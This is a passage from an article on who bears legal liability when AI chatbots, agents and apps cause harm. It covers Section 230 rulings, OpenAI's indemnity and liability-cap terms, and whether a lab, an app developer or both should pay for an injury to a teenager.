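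*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that Amazon has sometimes faced strict liability for physical products on its marketplace. In one California case, Amazon had stored, packed and shipped a laptop battery that exploded. An app directory does none of this, but an assistant that runs the app and handles the payment does more than list it.

Courts are also making Section 230 less useful to companies. In the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit, a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case can no longer appeal immediately, Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. It may first have to hand over evidence and go through a trial, which OpenAI can afford much more easily than a start-up can. The law still offers some protection elsewhere. In November, New York's highest court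 refused by four votes to three to hold social media companies liable for the 2022 Buffalo shooting (The Straits Times, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*).

Agents such as dots also act on other companies' websites, which raises the question of who is responsible for what they do there. Techdirt's *negligence* page describes an August ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, accesses a computer. It is harder to decide which person that is. If a dot breaks into a hotel's booking system while looking for a refund, a court might have to choose between the user who requested the refund and the company that built the agent.

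### What contracts shift

Contracts decide which company ends up paying. OpenAI's business terms from November 2023 are typical, though later versions may differ in detail. Customers accepted the usage policies and agreed to indemnify OpenAI (cover its costs) if a third party made a claim related to their application. OpenAI indemnified customers against claims that its services infringed copyright or other intellectual property, but not against injury claims.

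The terms capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and deliberate misconduct.

Suppose the study app has 2,000 customers, and its developer buys $6 of model calls per customer each month directly from OpenAI, for a total of $144,000 a year. If the family wins $2 million from OpenAI, OpenAI can ask the developer for the whole amount. If the family wins $2 million from the developer instead, and the developer blames a fault in the model, the developer can normally recover no more than $144,000 from OpenAI under the contract.

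The developer may not have $2 million. If it goes bankrupt, its promise to indemnify OpenAI is worth little, and OpenAI bears the loss. A lab could require developers to carry insurance, but the premium might keep a small company from starting.

The boy never signed this contract, so it can't take away his claim against OpenAI. The EU directive also stops companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, though in most cases they can still agree to divide the cost between themselves.

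### Who should pay

The app developer knows the product better than OpenAI does. It knows that its customers are teenagers and could block home experiments with dangerous gases for perhaps $3,000. OpenAI sees requests from many products and may not know that the reader is 15. Making OpenAI pay for every mistake could also lead it to refuse useful apps or demand much more information about their users.

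**The lab** can fix a fault once for everyone. If better training costs $300,000 and protects 10,000 products, it costs $30 per product, far less than building a separate filter for each. Labs also have more money than developers, who can't inspect the models they buy. But a change to the model affects every user. If OpenAI trains a model never to explain how chlorine gas forms, the model can't help chemistry teachers explain the reaction or warn cleaners about the danger.

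**Making both liable** gives the lab and the developer each a reason to prevent the harm it can, and the family gets paid even if the developer is bankrupt. But both companies may pay for the same tests, and then for lawyers to argue about who was at fault. A lab may also raise prices for careful developers to cover the careless ones, unless it learns to tell them apart.

For physical injuries, the EU's approach seems the best of the three. The boy has no way to know whether the model or the filter failed, so it is fairer to let him collect from either company and let them divide the damages between them. A court could assign most of the damages to the developer if the developer ignored OpenAI's warning about home experiments, or to OpenAI if OpenAI knew that the model gave such advice to children and told nobody.

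This would work better if courts didn't count a lab's safety advice as participation in the product's design. OpenAI could then help the study app's maker test its tutor without strengthening a future case against itself. A cloud company or directory owner that only passes a product along has less chance to prevent the harm, so it makes sense for its liability to depend on what it knew and whether it made the product look like its own.
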